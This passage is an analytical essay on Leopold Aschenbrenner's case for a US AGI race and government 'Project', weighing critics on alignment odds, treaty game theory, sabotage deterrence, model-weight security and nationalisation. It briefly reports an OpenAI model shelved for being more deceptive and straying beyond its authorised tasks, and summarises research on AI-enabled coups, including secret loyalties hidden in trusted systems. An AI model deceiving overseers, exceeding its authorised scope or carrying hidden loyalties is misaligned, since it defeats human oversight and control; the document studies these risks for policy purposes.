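Mowshowitz gives rough odds on exactly that. Aschenbrenner reviewed a draft of his essay, and Mowshowitz reports that the difficulty of alignment is a crux for both of them. With several years to spare and a serious effort, he puts the chance of solving alignment at about 40%. With little time and no solution already in hand, it is perhaps 10%. He warns that he holds these numbers very loosely. They support Aschenbrenner's claim that time matters, but they make his plan look grim. If an attempt to build up a long lead had an even chance of working, the overall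 chance of success would be

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.

The lead also has to be long enough to change the result. Mowshowitz points out that if alignment turns out to be easy, the United States will have forced a race it didn't need, and if alignment is hard enough, the extra time won't help. Even if the difficulty falls somewhere in between, the developers must recognise when to pause, because they will probably get only one chance.

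The MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either side finishes. He mainly criticizes a similar plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a coalition of democracies to gain an advantage by "scaling quickly". Tegmark thinks such a plan virtually guarantees that China will race too.

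He would let companies build "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific goals, as long as they met national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its makers could give quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. Countries would adopt these standards to protect themselves, as they do for medicines and aircraft, so the plan wouldn't need a treaty at the start. But an unsafe medicine mostly harms patients in the country that approved it, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone. A careful country's safety would still depend on the standards of a careless one, and Aschenbrenner expects countries to cheat in that situation.

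### When breakout pays

Katzke and Futerman take Aschenbrenner's premises and try to turn them against him. If superintelligence would let one state disarm another, then each state should see the other's project as a threat to its survival and consider attacking it. The United States could avoid that risk in only three situations:

- China doesn't understand what is at stake, in which case there is no race to win.
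- The United States hides its progress, which is hard to do with enormous data centres.
- China thinks it can still win, which means the race is close and there is no time for safety.

The last of these is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's argument. The two-year lead would allow the US to pause, but China would also see that it was losing. Aschenbrenner could answer that China might prefer a deal to the risk of nuclear war. That may be true, but safety would then depend on how Beijing reacts as well as on the size of the lead.

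Katzke and Futerman also dispute his treaty argument. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one state breaks the agreement, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their definition of the game requires this version.)

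Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps its word. Restraint is then worth 10*p*, and cheating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when

10*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* > 1/9.

A government would need to be only about 11% sure of its rival, so inspections could be far from perfect.

Aschenbrenner would reject the 2. If a successful breakout were worth 12, cheating would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and a treaty could survive only if inspectors caught cheating early enough for the other side to respond. But a breakout is worth 12 only if the winner can control the superintelligence it builds. If an uncontrolled one is worth 0, restraint beats a successful breakout once the chance of losing control is greater than one in six. The treaty argument therefore depends heavily on alignment, which Aschenbrenner treats as a separate problem.

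Katzke and Futerman also give a case in which building superintelligence is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement would only need to bring the 20% below 10% to reverse that decision. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

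All of this requires a way to catch cheats, and developments since 2024 favour Aschenbrenner on this point. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fairly modest amounts of computing power, and it sells the same family of models that it uses to speed up its own research. Inspectors would have trouble separating the superintelligence project from the commercial product. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms would make control harder.

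### Sabotage instead of trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs less trust. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), any state that tries to monopolise superintelligence can expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and go on to physical strikes. The three say this deterrence may soon exist between the major powers, and that they aren't recommending attacks.

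If the threat is credible, breakout stops being attractive, because a crash programme is worthwhile only if it survives to completion. The same threat applies to Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would be the country attempting breakout. A successful attack could use up the months the country had set aside for safety.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Aschenbrenner wants American labs to become that secure so that China can't steal their work. Protecting the lead this way would also take away the mildest ways a frightened rival could stop the project.

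Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, especially while leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would come at just that time, giving China six more months to act.

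### Whether Beijing is racing

Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though Donald Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also don't see the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes that story.

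A government's public behaviour is limited evidence of whether it is racing, because it might hide a decision to race. Mowshowitz makes this point about both the US and China, although in 2024 he thought it about 80% likely that neither government had recognised the stakes. Aschenbrenner's claim was also a prediction that the CCP would mobilise once AI had visibly transformed software engineering and the stock market. By late 2026 AI had changed both. If China still isn't racing, either its leaders don't share his view of superintelligence or they lack the chips to act on it.

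Preparing for the race therefore risks creating it. Rendall and colleagues recommend starting with cooperation that doesn't require either side to give up its position, such as bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety. They also think the United States should share solutions to alignment, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains from a rival losing control of its AI. By Mowshowitz's account, Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should consider keeping alignment research to itself, because the same research can make systems more capable. That worry is reasonable for some methods, but an alignment technique can't prevent an accident in China if China never learns about it.

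### Whether developers would slow down

A lead makes AI safer only if someone chooses to give up some of it for safety, for example by delaying a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

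OpenAI did this with strong American competitors and without anything like a two-year lead over China, which counts against the idea that a close race always forces developers to ignore safety. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited weeks for a new model, not the six months in Aschenbrenner's example. Holding back a release also doesn't stop a company from training the next model or using the withheld one for its own research, and during an intelligence explosion most of the danger would come from systems inside the lab.

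The example also shows that a country's lead can differ from a company's lead. If the United States were two years ahead of China but OpenAI were only two months ahead of Anthropic, OpenAI would fall four months behind Anthropic by pausing for six months. American developers could use the national lead only if they all slowed down together, which would take an agreement among them or a government with the power to make them do it.

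## Whether the US government should run the project

Aschenbrenner thinks only the federal government could make American developers slow down together. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the government will take charge of American AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and argues that it should.

### How Aschenbrenner expects it to happen

Aschenbrenner expects AI to shock Washington much as Covid did in early 2020. In late February of that year few American officials took the virus seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The AI shock might come from a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or from the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. He expects the Pentagon and Congress to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan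 Project. The labs would then "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner expects the project to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies, though he doesn't rule out full nationalisation. After the dangerous period the companies would sell civilian products, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Such an arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

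Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "descriptive", meaning that a government project is coming whether or not anyone likes it. He also argues that no other option is sane, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The government could take over and do the job badly, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how to make the project competent.

The Covid comparison makes a takeover look easier than it would be, because sending money to households and businesses is much simpler than merging rival companies. *The AI guys meet national security*, a Substack essay from June 2024, objects that Aschenbrenner imagines a political singularity as fantastical as his technological one, in which America's polarised politics and slow regulation stop applying by about 2027. Trillion-dollar computing clusters would need permits and environmental approval, and would raise antitrust questions.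 A badly frightened government might override these obstacles, so the prospects for a takeover depend heavily on how clear the shock is.

### Keeping the weights and methods secret

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is enough to justify the project. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he writes that he worries most about China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own at once, even if it had been far behind. Algorithmic secrets need protection years earlier, because developers are already discovering them and an employee can give away the key idea in a short conversation.

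Aschenbrenner's historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor. German scientists had made a mistaken measurement and had nothing to check it against, so they chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks that choice doomed their bomb project.

The best-documented theft he cites is from Google. According to the indictment, an employee named Linwei Ding pasted AI source files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google didn't detect it at the time.

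In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five levels of protection according to which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

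In 2024 Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at the bottom of a similar scale. The EA Forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most labs at level 2 or 3 and estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, wants to give American labs the option of level 5 within three years, according to one of its leaders in the FAR.AI talk *Security*. A crash programme that began in December 2026 would therefore finish in late 2029 if it took three years, or in late 2031 if it took five. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by 2030 in his 2024 essays, but his November 2026 letter to investors puts it in 2028, before the programme would finish on either schedule.

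This level of protection would change how the labs work. Aschenbrenner describes data centres cut off from the internet and defended like military bases. Researchers would work in secure government-style facilities under constant monitoring, and nobody could run code without several people's approval. The National Security Agency (NSA) would keep trying to break in to test the defences. An unnamed security expert estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10%. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a similar finding from RAND that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

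But the government could help secure AI companies without merging them. The NSA could test the defences of five companies, and the government could vet the staff of all of them. The research group Forethought argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging might help less than it seems to, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend but not necessarily fewer components, and it might provoke bigger attacks sooner. The government's security record isn't reassuring either, since Aschenbrenner's list of successful hacks includes the theft of 22 million of its security-clearance files.

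Aschenbrenner expects labs to complain that security slows them down, but argues that keeping 90% of their speed is better than losing their whole advantage to theft. At a 10% slowdown, the United States would lose only 1.2 months of its lead each year. However, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post, warns that security strong enough to stop state attackers would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else. If it halved the pace, the United States would lose six months of its lead each year.

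Aschenbrenner also wants the same isolation for the data centres that run finished models, but a model with no internet connection can't serve ordinary customers. The labs would have to stop selling their best systems or sell weaker ones. If they kept selling their best systems, rivals could train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation that guards and vetting don't prevent. In November 2026, the Business Times reported a crackdown on distillation.

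### Who would command it

Aschenbrenner considers it radical to leave superintelligence to private companies. He argues that a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. He notes that the special governance structures at AI labs collapsed when first tested. The US military, by contrast, could already seize power, but courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He also points out that nobody tries to limit the government's power over nuclear weapons by giving companies nuclear weapons too.

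One weakness of the nuclear chain of command, however, is that the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that polls show most Americans are uncomfortable with this, that members of Congress have tried to limit it, and that some other nuclear states involve more than one person in the decision. She sees a similar danger in the heads of AI companies, who individually make decisions about releasing models that could eventually harm millions. A project that copied the nuclear chain of command would move that power from an executive to the president, who is at least elected but would still decide alone.

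Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power:

- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, so they would no longer need human followers.
- Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system that others trusted.
- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons, strategy and hacking.

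Davidson and colleagues think the most likely coup plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Aschenbrenner is therefore right to worry about chief executives, but a government project would give the other two groups more control over the same systems. Merging the companies' projects would also remove the safeguard of having American rivals. An OpenAI executive planning a coup today would have to overcome Google's and Anthropic's models as well as the state. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which a full merger would make impossible.

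Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power, but calls the overall effect very unclear. Its case depends on the companies staying roughly level. If one of them went through an intelligence explosion months ahead of the others, its rivals could no longer do much to check its power, and Aschenbrenner's argument for public control would be far stronger. Defence contracting could be a compromise, because the Pentagon can impose security rules on several competing suppliers without merging them.

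### Safety under pressure

Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months when safety measurements are ambiguous and they have just received intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks companies under commercial pressure would do worse.

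The same intelligence reports would put pressure on the government, though. Forethought argues that a project created to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. The Manhattan Project is a precedent, since it continued after the German bomb effort had failed. OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under its own safety standards.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government project is a good idea, but proposes seven features to make one safer. The most important is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block new training runs. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Researchers would have protected ways to report danger and express dissent, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. The remaining features are a unit for dealing with rival states, research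 on verifying treaties, and limits on how far AI systems could automate the project's research.

The board would have to work very fast. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a safety report whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and notes that OpenAI's framework uses a factor of two. On Aschenbrenner's trend of one order of magnitude a year, a doubling takes about 3.6 months. If effective compute grew by five orders of magnitude in a year during an intelligence explosion, a doubling would take 22 days, and about four would occur between quarterly board meetings.

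Quick reporting is possible. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence, which within a year cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Deciding how to respond to an unclear warning is harder to speed up.

### The allied coalition

Aschenbrenner also wants the project to unite Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear research and promised not to use the bomb against anyone without each other's consent. He would offer countries outside the coalition much the same deal as he would offer China, if they gave up building their own superintelligence.

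The coalition would bring in DeepMind's researchers and the Asian chip suppliers, and the allies' consent could limit what an American president does alone. But in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from nuclear cooperation despite the wartime agreement. Allies who gave up their own projects would need stronger guarantees than Britain had.

### Whether a government project is inevitable

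Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts that AGI is coming and will be essential to military competition, but argues that this doesn't make a government takeover inevitable. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, steel and computing, and the government is only a customer for these. The government keeps the last few steps secret, such as the design of a B-2 bomber, and leaves the rest of the supply chain open. Nuclear weapons are the exception, but Tabarrok thinks AI will be more like electricity, a raw input that becomes a weapon only when the military adds its own secret data and tools.

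This described the models of 2024 better than those of 2026. A general-purpose model that can find an attack like the one on the HAWK signature scheme is worth stealing by itself, so keeping only the final steps secret protects much less. But Tabarrok has so far been right about ownership, because the companies that make these models remain private and sell to the public.

Gideon Futerman, who also co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, objects that the prediction isn't neutral. In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), he uses the idea of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. Governments don't choose which issues to treat this way by death toll alone. If pollution from a power plant killed ten people a year across the border, nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb the plant, but a missile that killed five might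 well bring a military response.

Futerman draws on Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis about how great powers have dealt with threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and climate change. Sears found that they tended to fail when each country put its own security ahead of the common danger, though there were partial successes, such as the response to the ozone hole. Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner is making the same failure more likely with AI by presenting China as the threat, and that officials who believe his forecast will create the race and the project it describes.

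Sears's cases can't show that national-security language causes the failure to cooperate, because rivalry between the great powers might cause both. Futerman also hoped that AGI would be too expensive to build without an emergency government effort, so that keeping the issue out of national security would delay it. Companies have paid for frontier models themselves, so that hope looks weak. But his main point still holds, that if Washington starts a project partly because influential people called it inevitable, the project's existence won't show that they were right.

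The Manhattan Project comparison also has critics. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that people choose historical analogies with reassuring endings, such as the nuclear arms race, which everyone knows the West survived. He adds in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) that AI came out of private companies and the technology behind search engines and advertising. The government would have to take control of an existing industry rather than build a new one as it did in 1941. Gibbons argues that AI also differs because people can do harm with a released model, while nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release.

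### Washington by December 2026

Official language quickly moved closer to Aschenbrenner's. In November 2024, five months after his essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In November 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which Caixin reports the White House has also linked to the Manhattan Project. The mission is much more modest. The Energy Department uses its laboratories' data and supercomputers to speed up science with AI, but the mission doesn't merge the AI labs or put their best models under federal command.

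In January 2025, however, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. Even if it had survived, it would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, which Anthropic trained with fewer operations than that threshold, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

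Talk of nationalisation returned in 2026, after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. In June, officials held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the government taking shares or a cut of the profits, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that Trump said a partnership "would be a beautiful thing." These plans are mostly about sharing wealth. A government with 10% of OpenAI's shares would receive 10% of any dividends, but the shares alone wouldn't give it the right to vet researchers or stop a training run.

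In his R Street commentary, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He argues that competition shows an industry which ideas work, and that under nationalisation officials would end up choosing the winners. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Aschenbrenner agrees with much of this about civilian products, so they mainly disagree about the first superhuman systems. Competition may well produce those sooner, but it gives a company little reason to pay for defences against Chinese intelligence when its rivals don't.

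The journalist Spencer Ackerman reaches Aschenbrenner's conclusion from the left. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the government to take the companies without paying for them. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act might allow the government to buy up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalisation, though experts dispute whether it would work without Congress or the courts.

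No such takeover has happened. In late 2026 OpenAI itself decided whether GPT-6.1 Astra was safe enough to release, and Anthropic was still lobbying Congress for a law that would let regulators block the most dangerous models. The federal government has the most control over chips, which it regulates through export licences. The labs remain competitors, and Congress hasn't appropriated trillions of dollars for a joint project.

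Aschenbrenner could still be right, since his deadline runs to 2028. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939, Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941, 28 months after the letter. The same interval after the Commission's report would end in March 2027, before his deadline.
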